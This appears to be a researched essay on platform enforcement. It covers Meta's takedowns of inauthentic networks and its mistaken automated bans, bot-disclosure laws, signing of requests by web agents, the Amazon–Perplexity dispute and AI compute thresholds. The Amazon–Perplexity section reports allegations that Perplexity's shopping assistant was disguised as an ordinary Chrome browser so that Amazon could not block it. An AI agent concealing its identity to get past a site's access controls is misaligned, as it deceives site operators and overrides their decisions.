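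Meta removed 52 networks from 34 countries in 2021, according to its *December 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report*. The independent *META CIB & Threat Dashboard* lists 214 coordinated and other hostile operations in 71 of Meta's reports between April 2018 and late 2025, or about 28 a year.

Meta still publishes these reports, but less often. They were monthly at first and later quarterly. Meta announced a change of format in August 2025 and now publishes twice a year, with reports in March and August 2026. The August report covers coordinated networks alongside fraud, terrorism, commercial spyware and AI security. With the slower schedule, voters may learn of an operation too late. The Armenian network in the table tried to influence the June 2026 election, and Meta reported on it two months after the vote. In October 2024, by contrast, Meta published a separate notice about Moldova,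 which voted that month.

Meta wrote that disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them", though it raises the operators' costs. Doppelganger stopped on Meta's platforms in late January 2026, returned in March to target Hungary before its election, and went back to targeting France and Germany in late May. Its operators also started several smaller campaigns with different tactics. The French and Spanish network got around Meta's rules on political advertising by buying non-political patriotic advertisements to build an audience, then posting political material to that audience for free.

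### Finding coordination from the outside

Researchers without access to Meta's records have to infer coordination from public posts. They usually count how often two accounts posted the same text or link, or reposted the same message, within a short time of each other. They then link the pairs that did so repeatedly into a network and examine its clusters.

The repetition matters because single coincidences are common. If 600 accounts repost a famous singer's message in the minute after it appears, they form 600 × 599 / 2 = 179,700 pairs, even if nobody organised them.

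Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022) tested the method in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*. Astroturfing means directing people to pose as ordinary citizens who happen to share a political opinion. The researchers searched Twitter's published archives of accounts it had tied to such campaigns for accounts that posted or reposted the same message within a minute of each other. On average, 74% of the accounts in each campaign had done so, perhaps because the people running them had little reason to do more than copy and paste. The behaviour was negligible among comparison groups of regular users. The 74% may be too high for campaigns in general, because the archives contain only those that Twitter caught, and clumsy copying makes a campaign easier to catch.

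Regular users are also an easy comparison. Suppose two people independently repost each of a singer's 100 messages within the first minute with probability $q$. On average, they will coincide $100q^2$ times. For casual followers with $q = 0.05$, that is one coincidence for every four pairs. For keen fans with notifications on and $q = 0.5$, it is 25 coincidences per pair. A rule that flags pairs with ten or more coincidences would clear the casual followers and flag the fans, just as the bot detectors flagged K-pop fans.

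Activists and party volunteers match even more closely, because they really do coordinate. A campaign office may send its volunteers a message at nine each morning, and hundreds may paste it into posts within minutes. The method would be right that they coordinate, but if they aren't deceiving anyone, treating them as a covert network would be a proxy error. To tell the difference, an investigator has to establish who the account holders are and whether they hide who organises them, which is seldom clear from public posts.

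AI has also made it easier for networks to avoid identical wording. The Israeli firm in Meta's table used an AI service to tailor each comment to the post it appeared under, so a search for repeated text would probably have missed them. Meta found some use of generative AI in every network in its August report. It says that detection based on behaviour and technical traces still works, but that claim is based only on the networks it found.

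### The argument over the definition

Critics have long objected that Meta can stretch the words "coordinated" and "inauthentic" to fit whatever it wants to remove. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, called the policy "somewhat cloaked in mystery" in *Hoodwinked 2* (2020). In its *Inauthentic Behavior Report* (Gleicher, 2020), Facebook acknowledged "gray areas" between acceptable and deceptive behaviour.

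The definition has also changed. Facebook's *December 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) limited the term to campaigns that depend mainly on fake accounts and aim to sway public debate for strategic goals. The August 2026 definition does not mention public debate and covers networks that work together to mislead people with false identities.

These differences change which networks the policy covers. Suppose a party pays real people to post its messages from their own accounts and tells them to hide the payment. The 2018 wording covers them because they mislead others about what they are doing, but the later versions do not, because nobody has a false identity. A ring of fake charities fits the 2018 and 2026 wordings but not the 2020 one. Meta's August report includes such a ring, 5,000 Instagram accounts in Uganda that impersonated charities to collect donations, but classes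 it as fraud. Meta removed the accounts regardless, but the classification affects the count of coordinated networks, and so any comparison between countries or years.

A second complaint is that Meta applies the rule unevenly. Sophie Zhang, a data scientist whom Facebook dismissed in 2020, told the *Guardian* that she had found an administrator of the Honduran president's page running hundreds of pages that posed as ordinary people. Facebook took almost a year to remove them. The company disputed her description of its priorities. Enforcement depends on someone choosing to investigate, so a network in a country that gets little attention can survive even when the rule is clear.

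Meta replies that it enforces against deceptive behaviour regardless of what the accounts post and whether the operation is foreign or domestic. Its August list partly supports this, since it includes operations from France, Spain, Israel and Ukraine as well as Russia and Iran. But the reply doesn't answer Zhang's complaint, which was about the order in which Meta examines networks, not how it judges them. To check that complaint, outsiders would need to know which suspected networks Meta left alone, and for how long.

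### The ban wave of 2025

In 2025 tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly banned them from Instagram or Facebook, many of them for breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* drew on reports from more than 500 people. Lucia, a 21-year-old in Texas who wants to work in juvenile justice, lost her account for just over two weeks. Meta did not tell her which post had broken the rules, and she wondered whether its AI had misjudged a photo of her and a friend of the same age in bikini tops. Meta accused Duncan Edmonstone, who has advanced lung cancer, of breaking a different set of rules, on cybersecurity, and he lost access to his patient support groups for 12 days.

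In May, Meta banned a former teacher whom the BBC called Ryan. He spent a month appealing, and in June a human moderator checked the case and upheld the ban. At the end of July, Instagram restored his account and apologised. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about him, he lost the account again, along with his Facebook account. The Facebook account came back two days later.

Meta acknowledged in June 2025 that it had mistakenly banned some Facebook groups, but denied any wider problem on Facebook or Instagram. It did not comment on individual cases, though it often reversed a ban after the BBC raised it. In July it announced that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and images relating to children. The reversals can't provide an error rate, because some of the 500 people may have deserved their bans and reporters tend to pursue the most convincing complaints. But they show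 that Meta could correct some mistakes quickly once someone there reviewed the case.

Complaints continued into the following year. Knowles (2026), in *Facebook, Instagram pages disabled after being wrongly accused of 'child endangerment'*, described four cases in the Chicago area, including that of a mother who lost contact with a support group for her daughter's diabetes. ABC7 News' *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts* reported that Meta had removed the accounts of a children's gym in California, its owner's personal account, and an account he kept for his dog. Meta can disable other accounts linked to the same person, so one mistaken ban can lead to others.

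### Appeals

Meta lets a suspended user appeal, and makes the ban permanent if the appeal fails. In principle the suspension is a rebuttable presumption, like the one Spamhaus applies to home mail servers, but a user who doesn't know which post caused the ban has nothing specific to rebut. Many users also suspected that AI decided the appeals. They said they could reach a person only by paying for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes customer support, and that even this often failed.

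In July 2026, *The New York Times* reported on five people who had lost accounts. The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026) summarises the case of Camille Hanson, who runs a Portugal-based English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. Meta accused her of fraud and deception in March. A week after she appealed, it replied that it would permanently delete her information and that she could not ask for another review.

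Athenia Rodney, who had run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. If the hackers posted the material, Meta correctly identified a violation but penalized the wrong person, and better image recognition would not prevent that mistake. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta staff on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the newspaper intervened. In the EU, the Digital Services Act also lets users take a dispute to an independent certified body, although its decisions do not bind the platform.

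Meta replied that all five bans came from older tools. It said its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. These averages could hide a worse record in particular languages or on particular rules. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays Meta employees' complaints to the *Guardian* that the AI handles nuance poorly, especially outside English, and that some teams have half their former staff. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* that language models had replaced people on about half of review requests by June, and that Meta aimed for at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year.

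### What the accusation adds

Losing an account for "unusual activity" is a nuisance and sometimes a financial disaster, but someone banned for child sexual exploitation is also accused of a serious crime. Ryan felt isolated and feared that the police would knock on his door. Another man, in a BBC report carried by RTC89FM, found it hard to tell relatives or colleagues what had happened, since they would not know that Meta was banning people by mistake. The fear of police has some basis, because American law requires platforms to report apparent child abuse images to a national clearing house that works with police. However, Meta's policy also covers conduct that need not lead to such a report.

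The break-even ratio from the first section can include this cost. Suppose a rule catches $r$ harmless people for every harmful one. It does more good than harm only if

$$H > r(L + S),$$

where $H$ is the harm it prevents per offender, $L$ the loss of an account and $S$ the additional harm of the accusation. If $r$ is 4 and $S$ is twice $L$, the harm prevented must be 12 times the loss of an account, not four times. Protecting children can easily justify a high ratio, because $H$ is so large. But much of $S$ is avoidable. Meta could disable a suspect account at once and withhold the label until a person had checked it, which would protect children just as quickly.

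People need to know the accusation to answer it. If a notice identified the post and said that Meta was still reviewing it, they could contest the accusation without being told that Meta had already found them guilty.

### The No Kings suspension

At about 1:30 p.m. on 17 October 2026, a national day of protest, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump. The account was offline for around 90 minutes, and organisers could not post until after 5 p.m. Legum (2026), in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*, compared Meta's two explanations. A spokesman first said very frequent posting, sharing or commenting had triggered an automated system. The organisers replied that they had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours.

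The next day the spokesman said the system had detected a tool built on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reading profiles, posts and hashtags in bursts of about four times the earlier volume. He explained that these rapid requests "resembled automated bot traffic" (Torff, 2026, *Meta Attributes Suspected Bot Activity for No Kings Instagram Suspension*).

In the first explanation, the error was in detection, because software misclassified busy people as a bot. In the second, the error was in the proxy. If a tool really was reading those pages, Meta's system correctly detected automation but wrongly treated it as a threat. Meta has a programme called cross-check, which lists accounts that need human approval before suspension, and such a list might have prevented this. In a statement three days later, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) asked why No Kings was not in the programme. They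 also criticised Meta for publishing totals of the accounts it removes but no measures of how well its enforcement works.

### The Oversight Board's account cases

The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, ruled only on individual posts and similar content until 2026. Its first decision on a disabled account was *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), issued on 4 June. Meta had permanently banned an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers, two of whose posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face. The Board agreed with the ban but was seriously concerned that Meta had acted on these threats only after the journalist complained through Meta employees she knew.

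The Board received more than 750 eligible public comments, mostly from people who did not understand why they had lost their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation material. Some said their appeals failed within moments. The Board wrote that an appeal is not effective if it runs the decision through the same automated process again. It wanted users to be able to give written reasons, and human reviewers to take priority in borderline cases, especially where a single violation leads to a permanent ban.

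The Board also found a gap in the penalties. Meta does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its content rules. The main step before a permanent ban is to stop the user from broadcasting live, which only people with more than 1,000 followers can do. Meta had restricted the banned user's account in this way ten times with little effect. The Board suggested stopping offenders from posting for a set period. This would also make mistakes less harmful, since an innocent person would be unable to post for a month instead of losing their account. Two of Meta's pages gave different thresholds for a 30-day restriction, one five strikes and the other ten.

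These were principles rather than formal recommendations because the case was a pilot. The Board's rules still prevent it from hearing appeals from people who have lost accounts. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) announced the second case on 2 December. It concerns an Instagram account that had posted nothing except its profile picture, which showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist movement. The account's name contained a racial slur. A human reviewer disabled the account in February after two users reported it. The Board will consider when a name or picture is enough to show what an account is for.

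In both cases, the account did contain what Meta objected to, and a person made the decision, so neither involves the mistake that most of the commenters described. The Board has not yet examined a mistaken automated ban for child exploitation.

### Speed, coverage and error

Meta says its automated systems usually block Doppelganger's advertisements before anyone sees them. Investigations are slower. Most accounts in the network that Facebook removed in November 2018 were created after mid-2017, so some had probably run for more than a year. Even when Meta acts quickly, it may be slow to restore an account. It restored No Kings the same afternoon, but took more than two months to restore Ryan's account the first time.

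Meta's mass bans cover far more accounts than its network takedowns. The 635,000 accounts it removed over child exploitation are about 400 times the total of the six networks in the table. Investigators can find operations whose accounts look harmless individually, but they can't examine every suspicious group. The two methods work together, since Meta uses what its investigators learn to build automated defences against the same operators. Its August report describes 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, too many for investigators to study individually, that were mass-produced in Pakistan and that Meta believes someone was storing for later use.

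Meta publishes no error rate for either method. The nearest figure, from its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, is that about one in ten content removals was a mistake. If the AI systems' 13% improvement applied to that rate, it would fall to about 8.7%, but Meta would still make more mistakes in total if it removed at least 15% more content. Investigators probably make fewer errors about who belongs to a network, because they assemble evidence from many accounts before acting. Their mistakes could also be serious, because Meta publicly names the organisations it blames.

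If a person spent ten minutes on each of the 1,565 accounts, pages and groups in the table, the work would take about 260 hours. At the same rate, the 635,000 would take about 106,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 60 people. Meta had revenue of $201 billion in 2025, so it could afford to have a person check every ban that carries this accusation, although the work would be distressing and Meta disables many accounts for other reasons. A human moderator upheld Ryan's ban, so these checks would not catch every mistake.

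## Laws and standards that ask bots to identify themselves

Before Meta suspended No Kings, its system detected a tool reading pages in rapid bursts but could not determine the tool's purpose. Lawmakers and engineers have proposed that such software identify itself. This could help enforcers even if deceivers ignore the request. If declaring a bot is very easy, most honest operators will do it, and the remaining undeclared bots will mostly belong to people with something to hide.

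The invented platform from the first section shows how large the effect could be. It had $H$ = 400,000 harmless bots and $D$ = 100,000 deceptive ones. Suppose that it now suspends only undeclared bots, that a share $q$ of the harmless bots declare themselves, and that no deceptive ones do. The share of undeclared bots that are deceptive is then

$$\frac{D}{D + (1-q)H}.$$

| Harmless bots that declare | Suspensions that are right, perfect detector | Suspensions that are right, 90% sensitivity and 1% false positives |
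|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 33% | 25% |
| 90% | 71% | 41% |
| 99% | 96% | 48% |

Most of the gain comes only when nearly all honest operators take part. The last column also levels off below 50%, because declaring removes proxy errors but not detection errors. With the imperfect detector and 90% participation, the platform would wrongly suspend about 130,000 accounts, more than 70% of them run by people. Declaring would not help these people, because they have no bot to declare.

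### California's bot law

California was the first US state to require some bots to identify themselves. Its law, Senate Bill 1001, took effect on 1 July 2019. The main prohibition, in *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, applies to anyone who uses a bot to communicate online with a person in California, but only if several other conditions hold.

California's law applies only to accounts that meet its definition of a bot. *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019), a note by the law firm Akin Gump, quotes the definition, which covers automated online accounts where a person is behind none, or almost none, of the actions or posts. The law therefore doesn't cover a political operative who types posts under forty invented names, and it probably doesn't cover someone who writes a third of an account's posts by hand.

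The user must also intend to mislead the other person about the bot's artificial identity, and must do so to knowingly deceive them about the content of the message. A bot that poses as a satisfied customer and lies about a mattress meets both conditions, but the law allows the bot to pose as a customer if it describes the mattress accurately.

Finally, the deception must be meant to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election. A bot that spreads false rumours about a vaccine does not break the law if it isn't trying to do either. The law might not cover the 42,000 chatbot accounts that X removed in July 2026 either, because their replies sold nothing to their readers.

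Anyone who discloses that the account is a bot is not liable. The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot deals with, but it need not name the operator.

These conditions limit the law mostly to the bots it targets, so it threatens very few harmless ones. They also make the law hard to enforce, because a prosecutor must find the operator, show that software ran the account, and prove two separate intentions. Legislators write proxy crimes to spare prosecutors this kind of proof, but California's law still requires it.

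The state does not seem to have publicly enforced the law in more than seven years. That is poor evidence of compliance, since X alone reports removing many undeclared bots. Individuals cannot sue under the law directly, though Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs might bring claims under the state's unfair competition law. Private plaintiffs under that law must have lost money or property, which rules out most voters misled by a bot.

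A 2025 bill, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 410* (2025), would have rewritten the law's main sections and added a definition of generative AI. It passed the state Assembly, but a Senate committee held it on 29 August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025), and the prohibition still has its 2019 wording. A separate California law, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that the companion is an AI if a reasonable person might take it for a human, regardless of intent.

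### Anonymous speakers and the burden of proof

In *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019), the legal scholars Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo argue that laws requiring bots to identify themselves conflict with the US Constitution's protection of speech, even though a label neither removes a post nor names its author. Some people use bots to joke, criticise or experiment, and a label can spoil a work that depends on readers being unsure what they are reading. Broad disclosure rules also fit their goals poorly, because they cover these bots but not people who deceive without bots.

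Lamo and Calo's most serious objection is that enforcement could expose anonymous speakers and enable censorship. American courts protect anonymous speech, including anonymous leaflets about elections, but the owner of an anonymous account accused of being an unlabelled bot may have to come forward to show that a person is writing. Such accusations can be mistaken. Followers of Horse_ebooks, a popular Twitter account, took it for a malfunctioning spam bot until 2013, when an artist revealed that he had been writing the posts himself. Political opponents could also make false accusations deliberately, and Lamo and Calo warn that companies and other governments could use a system built to remove unlabelled bots as a ready-made means of censorship.

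California's law avoids many of the objections to making bots identify themselves. An early version of the bill would have required platforms to take reports of undisclosed bots and act on them, but legislators removed that duty before passing it. The state has to prove that an account is a bot, so the owner does not have to prove otherwise. The law covers only bots used with intent to mislead people in connection with a sale or a vote, which leaves out jokes and art. The Constitution does not protect false advertising, but the part about elections is more open to challenge because courts protect political speech most strongly.

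To find out whether an anonymous account is a bot, the state would probably have to demand the owner's records from the platform. If a human turned out to be running the account, the state would have identified someone who had done nothing wrong. Platforms can also choose to make users prove they are human, as X did with its liveness check. The constitutional right to speak anonymously restricts only governments, so it doesn't stop private companies from doing this.

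### The European duty

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act instead puts the duty on the provider, the company that develops an AI system or has it developed. If the system interacts directly with people, the provider must design it so that they learn they are dealing with an AI no later than the start of the first interaction. The duty does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, or to some systems that the police use under legal authority.

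The European rule applies whatever the subject of the conversation, and nobody has to prove an intention to deceive. A customer-service chatbot that passes for a human breaks the European rule but not California's. A script that posts tide tables falls under neither, since it contains no AI and holds no conversation. The European rule carries fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, but it is much easier to enforce against identifiable companies. An anonymous operator who builds a network of fake people on a freely available model can break it as easily as any other rule.

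The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. An EU amendment passed that summer postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems but did not change this date. It also gave providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with a related duty to mark the text, images, sound or video their systems generate so that software can recognise the output.

### X's "Automated" label

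Platforms can require more than either law. X requires developers who run automated accounts through its API to turn on an "Automated" label, which appears under the account's name. The profile must also state who operates the bot, and the account must link to one that a person manages. This goes beyond California's law by giving readers someone to hold responsible. It also takes away the operator's anonymity, which Lamo and Calo would presumably dislike.

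On X, a labelled bot still may never like posts automatically, and it may reply only once each time someone engages with it. AI-generated replies need X's prior approval. In their study of wrongly flagged users, Ng and colleagues recommended that platforms define acceptable bot behaviour explicitly, and X's lists of permitted and forbidden cases come close to doing so.

However, labeling an account as a bot is not enough to get this permission. X permanently bans automation outside the API, so the hobbyist's script that logs in to the website would still be prohibited even if the profile said "bot."

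### Software that acts for a customer

AI agents that browse and buy things for people make automation a weaker sign of bad intent. A shop that sees software loading 200 product pages in a minute may be looking at a competitor copying its prices, a thief testing stolen cards, or a parent who asked an assistant to find a pushchair. California's law and Article 50 protect people who might mistake software for a person. They don't cover websites that receive requests, so neither requires the assistant to identify itself to the shop.

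To identify a visitor, a website usually starts with the user-agent string, a line of text in each request that names the visitor's software. Site owners can list these names in a file called robots.txt, along with the pages each one should avoid. The system depends on visitors giving a true name and choosing to obey. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) points out that when Amazon wanted to keep out Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, in September 2026, robots.txt was useless because Muse had no declared name to list.

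*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the weaknesses of existing methods for identifying bots. Anyone can copy another program's user-agent string. An agent that runs inside an ordinary browser may also have a good reason to give the browser's name, since some pages won't display properly otherwise. Companies can publish their bots' internet addresses, but many rent those addresses from cloud providers, so the list does little to show which company is using an address. Using a separate secret password for every website would work for a few partners but not for the whole web.

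### Signing a request

Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, propose cryptographic signatures instead. Their draft is part of Web Bot Auth, a project of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The agent's operator signs with a secret private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one.

The operator first publishes the public key in a directory on its own website. For each request, the agent assembles a short text containing the name of the site it is visiting, the address of the key directory, the signature's start and expiry times, and a fingerprint of the key. It signs this text with the private key and sends the signature with the request.

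The website reads the directory's address from the request, fetches the public key with the matching fingerprint, and stores a copy for later visits. It then rebuilds the signed text from the request and checks the signature against it. An impostor claiming to be a well-known agent fails this check because the impostor's key is not in that agent's directory. The website must look up each key together with the address that published it. If it accepted any key it already knew, a stranger with a valid key could claim someone else's address.

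A signature made for one shop won't work at another, because the shop's name is part of the signed text. Someone who intercepts a request could still reuse the signature at the same shop until it expires, so Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. The agent can limit reuse further by including the page it wants in the signed text.

A valid signature proves only that the request's signer holds a key published at that address. Meunier and Major write that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether the site has authorised the visit. An operator with a bad record can abandon its address and set up another. Email authentication has the same limit.

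The signature lets an agent build up a reputation. A shop that has had no trouble from one address over a million visits can reasonably trust the next visit. It can also block an address that has caused trouble without affecting its neighbours, whereas an IP blocklist would affect them too. New agents start with no record, though, so sites that admit only familiar names would favour large companies. Everyone who uses an agent also shares its address, so if a thief and a parent shop through the same assistant, the shop has to rely on the assistant's operator to deal with the thief.

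Meunier and Major also warn against reading anything into a missing signature. Most web requests are unsigned, and a site can't tell from a missing signature whether the sender is a person or a machine. This fits the calculation at the start of the section, where undeclared bots were no more suspicious than other bots until many honest ones declared themselves. The calculation also assumed that the platform already knew which accounts were bots, but a website usually doesn't know whether an unsigned request came from one.

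### Amazon and Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop for the user. The assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to go next. The user's own browser contacts the shop throughout.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the Amazon store. Perplexity then declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claim that the two companies agreed in 2024 to pause AI shopping on the store, and that Perplexity resumed it by disguising the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser.

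Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a district court barred the assistant from Amazon while the case continued. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains the judge's reasoning that customers could not give permission on Amazon's behalf for access to their own accounts. The Ninth Circuit, an appeals court, suspended the order about a week later and overturned it on 4 August.

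The appeal depended on who had accessed Amazon's computers. The judges held that the assistant is a tool and that the customer, whose browser sent the requests, had used the site. They worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminals for shopping with an AI browser. They also kept the ruling narrow, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The outcome might be different for an agent that contacted Amazon directly from its developer's servers.

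The court did not decide that agents may conceal what they are, and it noted that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asked whether this leaves Perplexity's users exposed. If so, a customer could face a legal claim because the company behind their browser chose not to declare its assistant.

On 10 September the Ninth Circuit refused to reconsider its ruling, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter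 a good deal because the ruling depended on how Comet works.

### Who gains from declaring

Amazon started blocking Muse the evening before it filed that complaint. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Amazon said that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent cannot see passwords. Amazon had also asked Meta to remove its store from Muse altogether, so it would presumably have blocked Muse even if Muse had identified itself.

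An agent's developer has little reason to declare in that situation. Let $v$ be the value of getting into a site, $b$ the chance that the site blocks a declared agent, $d$ the chance that it detects and blocks an undeclared one, and $L$ the extra loss from being caught, such as a lawsuit or a damaged reputation. Declaring pays when $(1-b)v > (1-d)v - dL$, which simplifies to

$$b < d\left(1 + \frac{L}{v}\right).$$

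Suppose a site detects 30% of undeclared agents. If being caught carries no penalty beyond being blocked, an agent is better off declaring itself only when the site blocks fewer than 30% of declared agents. If the site blocks all declared agents, declaring is better only when the added penalty for being caught, $L$, is more than 2.3 times the value of access, $v$. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity is an attempt to raise $L$.

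A site may have good reasons to refuse agents. Amazon compares them to food delivery apps, which it thinks should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. According to FindLaw, Perplexity argued in court that Amazon was more worried about shoppers seeing fewer advertisements. Amazon disputed this and said Perplexity's assistant would make shopping worse. Both motives may be real, but a shop that earns money from advertising has a reason to block even agents that do its customers no harm.

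Blocking agents that identify themselves can weaken the site's own defences. If honest agents expect to be blocked whether or not they declare themselves, they will stay undeclared, and the site will be back in the top row of the table, where most undeclared bots are harmless. Google avoided this with bulk email by delivering authenticated mail as long as few recipients complained, which gave honest senders a reason to authenticate. *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) reports that Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, has welcomed Muse. Amazon is blocking Meta's agent and seems to be planning to block Google's and OpenAI's too, according to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). An agent would then have reason to sign its requests at Shopify's shops and to pass for an ordinary browser at Amazon.

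## Training compute as a sign of a dangerous AI model

A shop can watch how a shopping agent behaves before deciding whether to block it. But regulators who fear that an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon want to identify risky models before anyone can use them, and preferably before training ends. They cannot observe the danger that early, so they ask developers how much computation the training will take. Developers whose training exceeds a set threshold must identify themselves, much as honest bot operators do by turning on a label.

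### What a developer counts

A language model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training shows it text in small pieces called tokens and adjusts the parameters so that it predicts the next token a little better. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for the arithmetic this takes:

$$C \approx 6PD,$$

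where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore uses about $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ floating-point operations (FLOP).

A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The Commission's example uses Nvidia's H100 chip, which peaks at 989 trillion operations a second, and assumes it achieves half of that. At this rate, $10^{25}$ operations take about 5.6 million chip-hours, or 2,600 chips running for 90 days. If a chip rents for two dollars an hour, this costs about 11 million dollars, and $10^{26}$ operations cost ten times as much.

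The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. A developer who reports $8 \times 10^{24}$ in good faith might really have used slightly more than $10^{25}$, but a model at half or double the threshold will be classified correctly. Detection errors are therefore rare among honest developers, and nearly all the problems with these rules come from proxy errors.

Regulators care about training compute because of *scaling laws*, the finding that models make fewer prediction errors as their training compute grows. Better prediction tends to bring new abilities, though not smoothly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Small versions could barely do arithmetic, but performance jumped once training passed about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Some researchers think such jumps come from the way tests are scored, since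 a nearly right answer gets no marks.

Compute also has practical advantages. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that developers can estimate compute before training starts, but nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists or count its users until its release. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model or its data. Using more compute costs more money, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

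Regulators have so far done little to check how much compute developers use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, US and UK approaches all relied on developers' self-reported figures. Cloud companies' billing records could expose a false report, but a company that trains in its own data centre has no such outside record. Software that analyses signals such as power use has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, though researchers have not systematically tested it on customers who disguise what they are running.

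### The rules and what they trigger

| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than $10^{26}$ operations | Revoked in January 2025 | Reports to the government on training plans, security and safety tests |
| EU AI Act | More than $10^{25}$ FLOP | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Notice to the Commission, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity |
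| California's SB 53 | More than $10^{26}$ operations | In force since 1 January 2026 | A public report on each new model and incident reports, plus a published safety framework if the developer's yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than $10^{26}$ operations, and yearly revenue above $500 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours |

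President Biden signed the executive order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it when he returned to office. The order set a lower threshold of $10^{23}$ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, on the reasoning that a small model of that kind could be dangerous. California's law counts the compute used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as in the original training run. New York's legislature first passed a version based on how much a developer had spent on compute, and the governor's amendments replaced this with California's revenue test.

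The European rule has the most steps. A model counts as "general-purpose" if it can do a wide range of tasks. The Commission takes training compute above $10^{23}$ FLOP, plus the ability to generate language, images or video, as a sign of this, but not a conclusive one. For example, it would not treat a model that used $10^{24}$ FLOP to learn only to transcribe speech as general-purpose, even though the model exceeds the compute threshold.

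The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and so poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Since companies book their chips in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the training compute before the main training run starts.

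This classification is a rebuttable presumption. With its notice, a developer can submit evidence, such as actual or forecast scores on standard tests, that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The developer has the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept the argument that good safeguards have removed the risk, because it treats safeguards as something the developer of a risky model must provide anyway. If the Commission accepts the rebuttal, the duties end, but the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

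The standard set by "the most advanced models" rises as the field advances, but the threshold in the Act stays the same. A model trained with $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP would have been among the best in 2023 but is far from the best now, so its developer has a much better case today. The Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold.

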